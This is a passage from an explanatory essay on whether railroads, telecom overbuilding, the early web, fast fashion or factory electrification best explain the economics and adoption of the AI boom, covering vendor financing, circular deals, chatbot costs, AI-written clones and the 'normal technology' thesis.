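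Suppose customers spend $120 million a year on data links between two cities, and a cable costs its owner $50 million a year in interest. One company could make a good profit on the route, and two could each make a small one. If four companies build cables, each earns $30 million a year and owes $50 million in interest. Sending more data through a finished cable costs almost nothing, so each owner would rather sell capacity cheaply than leave it unused, and prices fall. Legere described customers who noticed the surplus in 2001 and put off buying because they expected a better deal later.

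Powell blamed exaggerated forecasts for the price wars. Starr thinks they were the normal result of competition between networks with high fixed costs and interchangeable products. More than 50 American telegraph companies were operating in 1851, and by 1866 Western Union had a national monopoly. In 1904, 60 percent of American cities with more than 5,000 people had two unconnected telephone systems, and that competition collapsed too. Starr's explanation is more worrying for AI companies, because it implies that they could lose money even if demand grows as fast as they expect. For that to happen, customers would have to regard the leading models as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. EconoFact lists this as one way that both chip makers and software companies could lose their profits.

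### Manufacturers that lent to their customers

Many of the new carriers could not borrow enough from banks to equip their networks, so the manufacturers of switches and optical equipment lent them the money, a practice called vendor finance. If a manufacturer lends a carrier $100 million and the carrier spends it on the manufacturer's equipment, the manufacturer can report $100 million in sales, although it has received only a promise to pay. If the carrier fails, the manufacturer loses both the loan and a customer. It can seize the equipment, but other failed carriers are selling the same equipment at the same time.

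Nortel extended $150 million in credit to the carrier NETtel in 2000. NETtel filed for bankruptcy that October, and according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, the highest bid for its assets in December was $21.4 million.

In Euromoney in 2001, Peterson reported an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the nine biggest telecom equipment makers had about $25 billion at risk in loans to their customers. The 25 largest American banks averaged $91 billion in loans each, but banks must hold capital against losses, and few manufacturers had set money aside to cover theirs. The manufacturers' loans were also concentrated among a few weak borrowers. A single customer owed $1.7 billion of the $2.8 billion in customer debt managed by Motorola's finance arm. A McKinsey partner told Peterson that lending had still been partly rational for each firm, since it was competing for the next generation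 of equipment sales.

Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had agreed to lend Winstar, a broadband company, up to $2 billion. On March 30, 2001, Lucent withheld a payment of more than $90 million. Winstar defaulted on other loans, filed for bankruptcy in April and sued Lucent for $10 billion. Lucent replied that the suit had no merit and that Winstar owed it money, RCR Wireless reported. A carrier that relied on its supplier for credit was as vulnerable as the Northern Pacific had been when it relied on Jay Cooke's bank. Lucent's revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, according to Tunguz.

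### Global Crossing and WorldCom

Global Crossing had borrowed over $8 billion. In the second half of 2001 its revenue fell short, and many of its customers were carriers that also had money problems. It filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002. WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance company, owed $30 billion. On June 25 it revealed that it had misstated its earnings, by $3.8 billion according to the committee's chairman. It then had no valid audited accounts, so lenders withdrew. It filed for bankruptcy on July 21, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

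Fraud made the telecom boom look healthier than it was. Starr describes swaps in which two companies with spare network capacity sold each other the use of it. If each booked $150 million in revenue, the industry looked $300 million larger. But fraud was not the main cause of the collapse. Powell pointed out that WorldCom's shares had already fallen from the $60s to about $1 by the day before anyone learned of its false accounts. By some estimates the industry owed nearly $1 trillion, and it had cut almost 500,000 American jobs.

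The networks mostly kept running, as the railroads had. Powell said that customers had suffered only the most minor disruptions in the 23 bankruptcies of wireline and fixed wireless companies since November 2001. This was partly because a telephone carrier had to give notice before it ended a service, and the FCC could make it wait longer than the minimum 30 days. Senator Sam Brownback complained that the rule didn't cover internet access over cable, so the FCC had been unable to make the failed @Home keep serving its customers. A bankrupt AI company would be closer to @Home than to WorldCom, because it wouldn't be a telephone carrier either.

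### Circular deals in AI

DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) describes the pattern in AI, where a large company invests in a smaller one or lends it money, and the smaller one buys the large company's products. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, which became a major customer of Microsoft's cloud computing business. Amazon and Alphabet invested in Anthropic, which uses their clouds and chips. The chip maker Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius and rents computing power from them.

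In many of these deals, the supplier buys shares in the AI company, whereas Lucent made loans, and a carrier that missed a payment was in default. The AI company owes no interest on the shares. If it does badly, the supplier's shares lose value, but the investment itself can't force the company into bankruptcy.

Nvidia's arrangements with OpenAI have moved closer to lending. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that analysts were uneasy about Nvidia's announcement of a $100 billion investment in OpenAI. The announcement rested on a letter of intent, and by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the sum was "never a commitment" (The News International, 2026, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*). In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a possible guarantee for a giant campus in Ohio, along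 with $350 billion in financing for chips. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August is capped at $105 billion and covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

That limits Nvidia's liability, though perhaps by less than it seems. If OpenAI could not pay its rent because demand for AI had fallen, other tenants would probably be hard to find too, and the data centers would lose value at the same time as Nvidia's chip sales fell. Nortel's experience with NETtel was similar.

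The size of such deals relative to Nvidia's business is no longer a good reason to dismiss the resemblance to Lucent. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, from October 2025, estimated that the original OpenAI arrangement would account for at most 13 percent of Nvidia's expected 2026 revenue of $272 billion. Nvidia has since grown faster than expected, and Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give its revenue for a single quarter as $81.6 billion, or about $326 billion at a yearly rate. But the Ohio guarantee alone equals about a third of that yearly figure. Lucent's credit commitments came to between 15 and 21 percent of its peak revenue, depending on whether one uses eWeek's figure or Tunguz's. The comparison is rough, because a guarantee may never cost anything and Nvidia has high profit margins.

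Outside lenders may take over some of the risk. In August 2026, six Wall Street firms announced a plan to raise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) calls this a huge warning sign, because many of those customers had struggled to get ordinary credit. The plan would make the financing less circular, since the new lenders would share the losses in a bust with Nvidia.

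### Profitable builders that now borrow

A stronger objection to the telecom comparison is that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which are among the few companies that run the largest data centers (the hyperscalers), were already very profitable when the AI boom began. Global Crossing was a new company that had to borrow before it had customers. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, find that the leading AI investors have historically carried much less debt than other American companies. They also note that businesses using information technology drove the investment boom of the 1990s, whereas the companies that produce it are driving this one. A few boards of directors could therefore either sustain the present boom through a bad year or end it.

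The objection weakens if, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, these companies' spending outgrows their cash flow in 2026. The World Bank notes that hyperscalers make up a growing share of the index of highly rated corporate bonds, and that their deals are becoming more complicated. Aldasoro and colleagues report that private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) to companies in AI, big data and cloud computing has grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

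The funds charge these borrowers 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, about the same as the 6.1 they charge everyone else. Yet share prices imply that AI companies will earn extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. A lender gets only its interest however well the borrower does, which could explain why lenders don't share the shareholders' excitement, but not why they think an AI company is no riskier than an average borrower.

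OpenAI has no older business to support it. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* reports that in 2025 OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue, while its agreement with Oracle called for payments averaging some $60 billion a year in the years ahead. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. That is far more than in 2025, but it still would not cover the Oracle payments. Wang and Chen recommend judging each part of the industry separately, because hyperscalers may have strong finances while data center developers and AI labs do not. The telecom comparison fits the developers and labs better than it fits Microsoft.

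### What a new owner could do with the capacity

The telecom comparison is weakest when people use it to reassure the public. A fiber cable carries whatever its customers send. Global Crossing supplied nearly every major carrier in the world, and during its bankruptcy it still completed financial transactions and linked research telescopes across Europe. Whoever bought such a network could sell capacity to any service, including ones not yet invented.

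Much AI capacity instead serves the models of its owner or of one large tenant. The restriction is mostly commercial, since the chips can run other companies' models and cloud companies already rent them out by the hour. A new owner of OpenAI's Ohio campus could also rent out its chips, but it would need many smaller customers to replace OpenAI. It would need them soon, because analysts expect most AI processors to be useful for only three to five years.

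### The web on telephone lines

The internet began as a network funded by the government rather than by investors. In *Inventing the Internet* (1999), the historian Janet Abbate traces it to the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's research agency funded. From 1969 it linked computers at universities and research centers over lines leased from the telephone company. Its planners wanted researchers to share expensive machines, but users took to email, which the planners had barely considered. The engineers who later designed the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, required little of each network that joined, so many kinds of network could connect. The National Science Foundation then paid for a national backbone, which it restricted to research and education and retired in 1995. People therefore had about 25 years to find uses for the network before anyone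 expected it to repay what had been spent on it.

In *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015), the economist Shane Greenstein emphasizes innovation from the edges, meaning that many small firms could try things without permission from a dominant company. An internet provider needed little more than a set of modems, some telephone numbers and a leased line to the backbone. Thousands opened, and by the late 1990s most Americans could reach several with a local call. The providers experimented with prices and services, and large companies copied what worked.

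A modem turned data into tones that an ordinary telephone line could carry. Most American households paid a flat monthly fee for local calls, so going online added nothing to their telephone bill. The computer was a bigger obstacle. The Census Bureau found that only 37 percent of households had one in 1997, so many families had to make an expensive purchase to get online. Some also paid for a second telephone line so that they could still receive calls while online. Starr reports that two million households gave up their second lines once they had faster connections.

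Old telephone lines made it easy to get online, but they also limited what people could do there. At a modem's top speed of 56 kilobits a second, a four-megabyte song took almost ten minutes to download. Millions of new users on such slow lines could not fill the carriers' long-distance cables, which is one reason telecom and the web fared differently. Legere blamed the slow spread of broadband, or high-speed access, for Global Crossing's missing traffic. In reply to similar complaints, Starr said that about 80 percent of households could get broadband by 2002, but only 10 percent subscribed. He thought the problem by then was that most people saw little reason to pay for it.

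AI is clearly easier to access than the early web was. A chatbot's answer is mostly text, which any phone can display and any connection can carry, so a new user gets nearly the full service on the first day. IEEE ComSoc contrasts this with the late 1990s, when it says internet users had to obtain a high-speed line. Broadband did require one, but most of those users began with dial-up.

The resemblance is weaker on the supply side. Greenstein's providers could start small because the telephone network and the research backbone already existed. Training a leading AI model takes billions of dollars, so only a few companies can try. Small firms can build products on those companies' models, but then they depend on a supplier that may decide to compete with them. They can also run models that other developers have published for download.

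### The cost of each answer

The web comparison is weakest on cost. A website's owner makes a page once and can then send out copies for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute each new reply on expensive chips. A New York Times guide from September 2025, quoted in a comment on IEEE ComSoc's blog, says that running a chatbot costs significantly more than running an ordinary website. The guide gives no figure per question, and the cost varies greatly between a one-line answer and a long programming task.

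As a hypothetical example, suppose a web page costs a hundredth of a cent to serve and a chatbot's reply costs half a cent. Serving someone who makes 20 requests a day would cost the website 73 cents a year and the chatbot $36.50. If advertisers pay $20 a year to reach that person, the website makes $19.27 and the chatbot loses $16.50. Each additional user like this would add to the website's profit but increase the chatbot's losses.

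According to the same guide, OpenAI said that its $20 monthly subscription at least covered the cost of delivering the service, but fewer than 6 percent of ChatGPT's users were subscribers. The free version was losing money, and the company had not yet tried advertising. EconoFact points out that Google and Facebook found ways to earn money from free services only after the dot-com crash, so early losses don't mean that a service will never be profitable. But a chatbot company has to earn more from each user than a website does, or find much cheaper ways to compute its answers.

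The cost of answers also connects the web comparison to the telecom one. In the 1990s, new internet users paid for much of the necessary equipment themselves, including their computers and telephone lines. A new chatbot user needs only a screen and a connection, and the AI company has to supply the computing. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects delivering AI to customers to eventually take 80 to 90 percent of the infrastructure, and building models only about 10 percent. If he is right, each new free user adds to the bill for data centers, and somebody has to lend or invest the money before that user pays anything.

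## The case for the fast fashion comparison

On August 3, 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one line on social media: "entering the fast fashion era of SaaS very soon". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription, such as a sales database or a payroll system. Altman did not explain the remark, but it was about what people make with AI, while the railroad and internet comparisons are largely about who pays for a network.

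His supporters took it as a forecast about speed. The consultancy Digital Leadership Associates, in *Yesterday, Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, sent a ripple*, predicted that developers would build programs in days instead of months, charge less for them and see them become obsolete sooner. A personal blog post, *Fast Fashion and Generative-AI* (2026), goes further and argues that people won't pay for a program built to last when they can get one that meets today's needs for far less. When their needs change, they can ask AI to rewrite the whole program, so nobody has to maintain the old code. Expensive custom software would survive, as tailors have.

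Critics accept much of this forecast but dislike the result. Cerillion's *Cut from a different cloth* warns of "slopware", dozens of similar tools that look polished and soon disappear, leaving customers without their data. It points to "vibe coding", the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's term for asking an AI model for a program and ignoring the code. One man who had built a subscription product with an AI coding tool wrote in March 2025 that strangers were bypassing the payment system and filling his database with junk. Cerillion sells software, so it has an interest in concluding that businesses will still want carefully built products. It does concede that AI could meet needs that were previously too small to serve profitably.

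Investors mostly worried about companies that sell software subscriptions. Catenaa's *Billions Wiped Out as AI 'Fast Fashion' Fears Hammer Software Sector* (2025) linked a fall in software shares that August to Altman's remark. The German company SAP lost €22 billion in market value, though some analysts thought the selling had gone too far. Software shares fell further in February 2026, after Anthropic released an add-on for routine legal work. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, puts that loss at $285 billion in 24 hours. Altman was more cautious by then, and told a conference in New Delhi that AI would be "quite bad" for some software companies (Çıtak, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

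### Small batches and quick restocking

Caro and Martínez-de-Albéniz (2015), in *Fast Fashion*, count a clothing company as fast fashion only if it responds quickly to demand, changes its stock frequently, and sells fashionable designs at affordable prices. They exclude the American chain Old Navy because it is cheap but slow.

A traditional clothing company settles its designs six to twelve months before they reach the shops. Zara and H&M work on one garment at a time instead of a whole collection, and they follow trends that others have set. If the right fabric is available, they can get a new design into shops in about six weeks. Caro and Martínez-de-Albéniz counted an average of around 120 new items a week in the women's sections of the two companies' American online stores in late 2013.

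Fast fashion retailers pay more to produce clothes quickly. In *The Value of Fast Fashion*, Cachon and Swinney (2011) note that Zara made most of its designs in Europe and North Africa, where factories charged more than those in Asia. The extra cost can be worthwhile because faster production lets a retailer order later, and a retailer that orders early has to guess how much it will sell.

Suppose a garment sells for $20, costs $8 to make and clears for $2 if nobody has bought it by the end of the season. Each missed sale costs the retailer $12 in profit, and each leftover garment costs it $6. It should increase its order until the chance of having enough for every customer reaches

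(price − cost) ÷ (price − clearance price) = 12 ÷ 18 = 2/3

Suppose also that the retailer expects demand for 1,000 garments, and that demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 400, so it falls between 600 and 1,400 about two-thirds of the time. The best order is about 1,172 garments. With perfect foresight the retailer would earn $12,000 on average. With this forecast it misses an average of 88 sales and has an average of 260 garments left over, which together cost it about $2,620. If it can wait for a forecast with a standard deviation of 100, the best order is about 1,043 garments and the expected loss falls to about $655, a quarter of what it was, because in this model the loss is proportional to the forecast error.

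The retailer can also split its order. Suppose its forecast is still poor, but a nearby factory will make more garments at $10 each once the first ones have gone on sale. The best first batch is then about 730. On average the retailer orders another 330 and has 60 left over, and its expected loss is about $1,020, even though each garment in the second batch costs $2 more. This assumes that the second batch arrives while customers still want the garment, so a factory that needed six months would be no use, however cheap it was.

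The online retailer Shein makes small quantities of each design and mass-produces the ones that sell. According to *In review* (2026) in The NOISE, a University of Manchester magazine, the company at one time added between 2,000 and 10,000 styles a day to its app, and its average price in 2024 was £7.90.

A railroad company has to build ahead of demand, because a line between two cities earns little until it reaches the second one. A fast fashion company makes much of its stock after customers have shown what they want. People who write programs with AI can likewise release a rough version and improve it only if anyone uses it.

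### More clothes, fewer wears

In the example, a better forecast cuts the leftovers from 260 garments to 65. Fast fashion companies may therefore waste less on each style, but brands overall make almost twice as much clothing as they did before 2000, according to *The environmental price of fast fashion* (Niinimäki, Peters, Dahlbo and colleagues, 2020). Clothing and footwear made up about 30 percent of people's spending in the European Union and Britain in the 1950s and only 5 percent by 2020, although people owned more clothes by then.

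The average time people use a garment also fell by 36 percent from its 2005 level, and the average American buys a new one every five and a half days. Niinimäki and colleagues put the industry's yearly waste at more than 92 million tonnes and its water use at 79 trillion liters. These figures cover the whole fashion industry, including companies that don't sell fast fashion, so they overstate what Zara and its rivals are responsible for.

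With AI, people may therefore waste more in total, even when each item costs almost nothing and suits the person who asked for it. Someone who once commissioned one illustration may now generate forty and keep one. An office that used to share one spreadsheet may now have a dozen small programs, including several that nobody remembers how to use.

### Cut-up stockings in Nottinghamshire

People complained that cheap clothes were badly made long before Zara existed. In the villages around Nottingham, framework knitters made stockings on hand-operated machines. They traditionally knitted each stocking as a tube, according to Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006). Early in the nineteenth century, some hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters, began to use wider frames to make flat cloth, which workers cut into shapes and sewed up at the back. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill,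 so hosiers paid less for the work, according to the local history site Knitting Together.

The knitters objected to the stockings made on the wide frame, not to the frame itself, which they had long used for pantaloons and other goods. The Nottingham Review wrote in December 1811 that men were breaking frames because the stockings made on them were "deceptive to the eye" and would ruin the trade's reputation. A charter from Charles II provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles", and the knitters believed it allowed only stockings made in the old way.

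At first the knitters disabled frames without lasting damage by removing a part called the jack-wires. When the hosiers would not compromise, a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold on March 11, 1811. The men who broke them were the first Luddites. A year later, "General Ludd" threatened in a letter to hang a hosier named George Rowbottom unless he gave out only work that was "full fashion full price and proper size". "Full fashion" meant that the knitter shaped the stocking on the frame.

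The demands for good stockings and good wages appear together in the letter to Rowbottom, and historians can't easily separate the two. Trade was bad, food was expensive and piece rates were falling. In late March 1811 the hosiers recommended that everyone pay the old prices for full-fashioned work. The agreement seems to have held over the summer, but it collapsed as trade worsened in the autumn and hosiers made more cut-ups.

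Illustrators and programmers who object to AI output are in a similar position, since many earn their living by meeting the standard they defend. Their complaints may still be right, as the knitters' may have been, but they are poor evidence of what customers will do. Cheap cloth found buyers throughout the industrial revolution, regardless of what makers of better cloth thought of it.

### Slop and kitsch

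The usual complaint about AI text, pictures and music is that they are "slop", attractive at first glance but with little behind them. There is a lot of it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) cites estimates that AI had generated half of the photos on the stock picture site Adobe Stock by April 2025, more than 300 million of them, and 28 percent of the music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer that September. Both figures count what people supplied, not what anyone looked at or listened to, so they don't measure adoption by Edgerton's standard, which is use.

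Klinge and colleagues prefer the word "kitsch", which art dealers in Munich used around 1870 for cheap pictures. Following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, they describe kitsch as work that appeals to stock emotions in a competent, conventional style and adds nothing to what its audience already feels about the subject. They argue that the way companies train AI models almost guarantees kitsch. A model first learns to predict the next word in existing writing, which favors common phrases and themes. Companies then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, which favors whatever most people like.

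To test this, they took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words each from a fiction competition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarized the premise of each story and then wrote a new one from the summary alone. Readers saw the two stories side by side without knowing who had written them, and chose the kitschier one. In a first trial with 60 readers, the AI stories got 50.7 percent of the votes, no better than chance.

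The vote tied because readers defined kitsch differently. Some thought it meant sentimental, and others thought it meant badly written or quirky. For the main experiment, the researchers asked 101 new readers to choose one of four definitions before voting on which story was kitschier. The AI story received 85.1 percent of the votes from readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged and 70.6 percent from those who defined it as easy to read. Both definitions are close to the ones scholars use. The AI story received only 31.8 percent of the votes from readers who thought kitsch meant bad art.

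Readers also said which story they enjoyed more, and they chose the AI version 67 percent of the time. Among those who defined kitsch as easy reading, readers who found the AI story kitschier tended to like it more. So even if the critics are right about the style of AI writing, they may be wrong to expect readers to reject it. Similarly, people who know the case against fast fashion still buy the clothes.

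The experiment used only ten pairs of stories and one model, GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. It is good evidence about how that model wrote short fiction, but the claim that AI training must always lead to kitsch rests on argument. The experiment also did not measure whether readers thought about the stories later. A reader who enjoys a story for three minutes may never think of it again or may go back to it for years, and the comparison with fast fashion depends on which is more common. Klinge and colleagues extend their argument to computer code, which they expect to be conventional when AI writes all of it, but being conventional is a much smaller fault in code than in poetry.

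### Cloned office software and rebuilt games

Fast fashion also relies on copying, and by the autumn of 2026 people were using AI to copy software quickly. Some of the clearest cases involve video games. Companies usually sell games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists "decompile" a game by writing readable code that does the same thing, so they can modify the game, preserve it or move it to another machine. Decompiling a medium-sized game used to take a team of volunteers years.

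On October 15, 2026, the hobbyist website decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that AI had broken the community side of the work, as quoted by Koebler (2026) in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It Too Easy*. Newer models such as GPT-6-Astra followed complicated instructions much better than earlier ones and wrote more natural code. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other groups have also given up.

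Encounter's complaints are similar to the knitters'. Volunteers would spend a long time decompiling a game, then opportunists would take the code and rush out a version that barely worked. Others had AI finish a project that people had started, without contributing anything to the original. In a related problem for small game developers, people use AI to imitate their games without looking at the code.

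Office and design software is a larger target. In the days before decomp.dev closed, people released mostly functional AI-written clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe's design programs. The originals normally cost hundreds of dollars a year. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers kept telling him the subscription business was dying.

These cases support the comparison on copying and price, but not on how long things last. A faithful reconstruction may keep an old game playable for decades. Koebler doesn't report how many people use the office clones or for how long, and a clone that someone tries once and deletes does Microsoft little harm.

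Copying is also easier to automate than inventing. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress partly to an AI agent's ability to check its version automatically against the original program. Someone who wants a new kind of program has no original to check against, and has to find out from users whether it is any good. Fast fashion companies also depend on designers who take risks, but clothing designs have little legal protection, whereas software has copyright. The clones are in a legal gray area, and courts may still rule against some of them.

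### Payroll systems and throwaway tools

Even if anyone can make a program cheaply, a business may still prefer to buy one. The economist Ronald Coase argued in the 1930s that whether a company buys or makes something depends largely on the cost of dealing with a supplier. Kahn applies this to software. Standard products such as accounting systems are easy to specify in a contract, so companies will probably go on buying them. Companies are more likely to make for themselves the small, unusual tools whose requirements keep changing.

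Oliver Hart, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, told Kahn that AI gives companies reasons both to keep buying software and to write their own. It lets a vendor tailor its product to each customer at lower cost, which favors buying. But a vendor that makes it hard for customers to move their data gives them a reason to write their own programs. Some companies may start to do so only to negotiate a better price, and the vendor would then lose money because of cheap software that its customer never used.

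James Cortada, a historian of information technology who worked for many years at IBM, thinks companies will avoid replacing critical systems with AI-written ones. He compares replacing them to changing a tire on a moving car. Companies took four decades to move from COBOL, an old programming language, to newer ones, and most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud. Cortada said this in March 2026, before the wave of clones that autumn. The clones weaken any argument that AI can't write such software, but his point was about the risk of switching. If a new payroll system failed and a company couldn't pay its staff for a month, the harm would outweigh any savings from the cheaper system.

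Fast fashion companies depend on plain clothes. Caro and Martínez-de-Albéniz report that basic items such as white T-shirts made up at least 70 percent of H&M's range and at least 40 percent of Zara's. The companies order these in large quantities, months ahead, from low-wage countries. Fashionable items draw people into the shop, but the basics bring in most of the money. If software follows the same pattern, people will throw away many small tools but keep their accounting systems. Similarly, Morgan Stanley analysts thought investors were underestimating established vendors' ability to use AI themselves (Fortune, 2026).

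Kahn's closest precedent is desktop publishing, which let offices design and print their own documents from the 1980s onward. The number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, and employment in printing peaked at about 680,000 in 1998, although many people had expected the technology to put commercial printers out of business. Printing grew because the new tools also made it easier to open a shop, though typesetters and other specialists lost their jobs. Competition among the additional shops reduced profits, and the industry eventually consolidated. Software vendors could likewise multiply for some years before their profits suffer, in which case the investors who sold in February 2026 were partly right but sold too early.

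### How software differs from clothing

The retailer in the ordering example lost money because it had to make garments before it knew how many people wanted them. A software developer doesn't have this problem. Once a program exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so the developer never has too many or too few. Running an AI model costs money each time, but many AI-written programs don't need the model once they are written.

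That difference affects profits. Cachon and Swinney point out that shoppers who expect a clearance sale may wait for it, and that small batches discourage waiting because there will probably be little left to clear. Software can't sell out, so its sellers can't discourage waiting this way. Caro and Martínez-de-Albéniz found that Zara and H&M earned roughly 50 percent more gross profit on each dollar of stock than Gap and Uniqlo did, which they attributed to quick response. Software sellers have no stock to manage, so they would face low prices and imitators without the advantage that made Zara rich. A fast fashion era could therefore be worse for them than the original was for clothing retailers.

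The comparison also leaves out the equipment behind AI. A workshop can start sewing with a few machines and some cloth, but a model that writes programs needs data centers. Cerillion expects AI companies to collect money from thousands of small developers, much as manufacturers do from clothing brands, but the AI companies have to spend a great deal on those data centers first. Two weeks after his fast fashion remark, Altman warned that some investors could get "burnt", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*. Fast fashion is therefore a better comparison for OpenAI's customers than for OpenAI, which, like a railroad owner, has to pay for capacity before anyone uses it.

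Finally, clothes are often cheap because the fabric is thin and the sewing hasty, whereas AI has become better as it has become cheaper. Encounter, despite having every reason to resent the newer models, still thought they wrote better code than the old ones, and the price of any given level of ability has dropped as newer models arrived. The owner of a badly written program can also have a later model rewrite it and repair its security holes, while a shirt doesn't improve when the factory buys a new machine. People who replace their programs every year will still need to get their data out first, but they may be switching because the new programs are better, as they once did with mobile phones, and not because they are tired of the old ones.

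## The case for a different precedent, or for none

Some writers think railroads, the internet and fast fashion are the wrong comparisons. The most influential alternative is the electrification of factories, which took decades because owners had to rearrange their plants to benefit from it. Kayser-Bril instead compares AI to cars in central Europe, which spread even though many people disliked them. Others argue that no earlier technology is a guide, because AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI.

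### Electric motors in the factory

By 1990, companies had bought many computers, but productivity (output for a given amount of labor and equipment) had barely increased as a result. To explain this, the economic historian Paul David argued in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* that factories had gone through a similar delay with electric motors.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories powered their machines before electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

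American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they usually swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that they could shut down a department that had no work. The last step was "unit drive", a separate motor for every machine, which eliminated the shafts.

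The energy savings had little effect on total costs. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. If fuel was 2 percent, saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by half a percent. The larger gains came from the layout. With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had hung, and move one machine without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often got 20 to 30 percent more output from the same machines, floor space and workers.

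Such gains took much longer to show up in national figures. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that growth in manufacturing output outpaced growth in labor and capital inputs by less than 1 percentage point a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 points a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the acceleration probably had a common cause.

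David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. A factory with shafts and belts might spend $90 to make a crate of goods, in a building its owner has already paid for. A new electric factory might spend $75 a crate, plus $20 to cover construction. The owner would keep the old factory, because $90 is less than $95. Someone with no factory would have to pay the $20 either way, so they would compare $95 with $110 and build the electric one. Electricity therefore spread largely as companies built new plants, and the 1920s were a good time to build. Utilities had also cut their prices in real terms since 1914.

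Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws ended this mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories. The delay of about forty years therefore depended on the age of buildings, the price of power and immigration policy, so adding forty years to ChatGPT's release date is not a sound way to predict when AI will produce similar gains.

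### AI as a "normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this way of thinking its current name in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They expect organizations to set the pace of adoption. Summarizing the argument later in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products with it, changed how their staff work and dealt with regulation.

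Narayanan and Kapoor have had to defend their thesis that AI is a normal technology from supporters as well as critics. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them concluded that AI must be normal after all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these people may not have understood the thesis. It concerns how fast people put AI to use, so the quality of a new model neither supports nor refutes it.

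In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted that agents could now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

The same month, they answered Thompson (2026), who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent, but considers its dangers abnormal. They replied that their view of those dangers rests on a separate argument about whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker does not have to reorganize a company before doing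 harm, so the electricity comparison is a guide to AI's economic effects but not to its misuse.

Thompson's economic figures are weaker support than they look. National statistics from 1905 would have shown little effect from factory motors, so an economist could not have used them to tell whether the motors were changing the economy slowly or failing to change it. Ordinary growth in 2026 is also consistent with a rapid change that has not started yet.

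In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. By November he and Kapoor were founding a research organization to study what slows AI's effects down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their example of a bottleneck is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether drug testing could be made faster, so they don't regard the delay as fixed.

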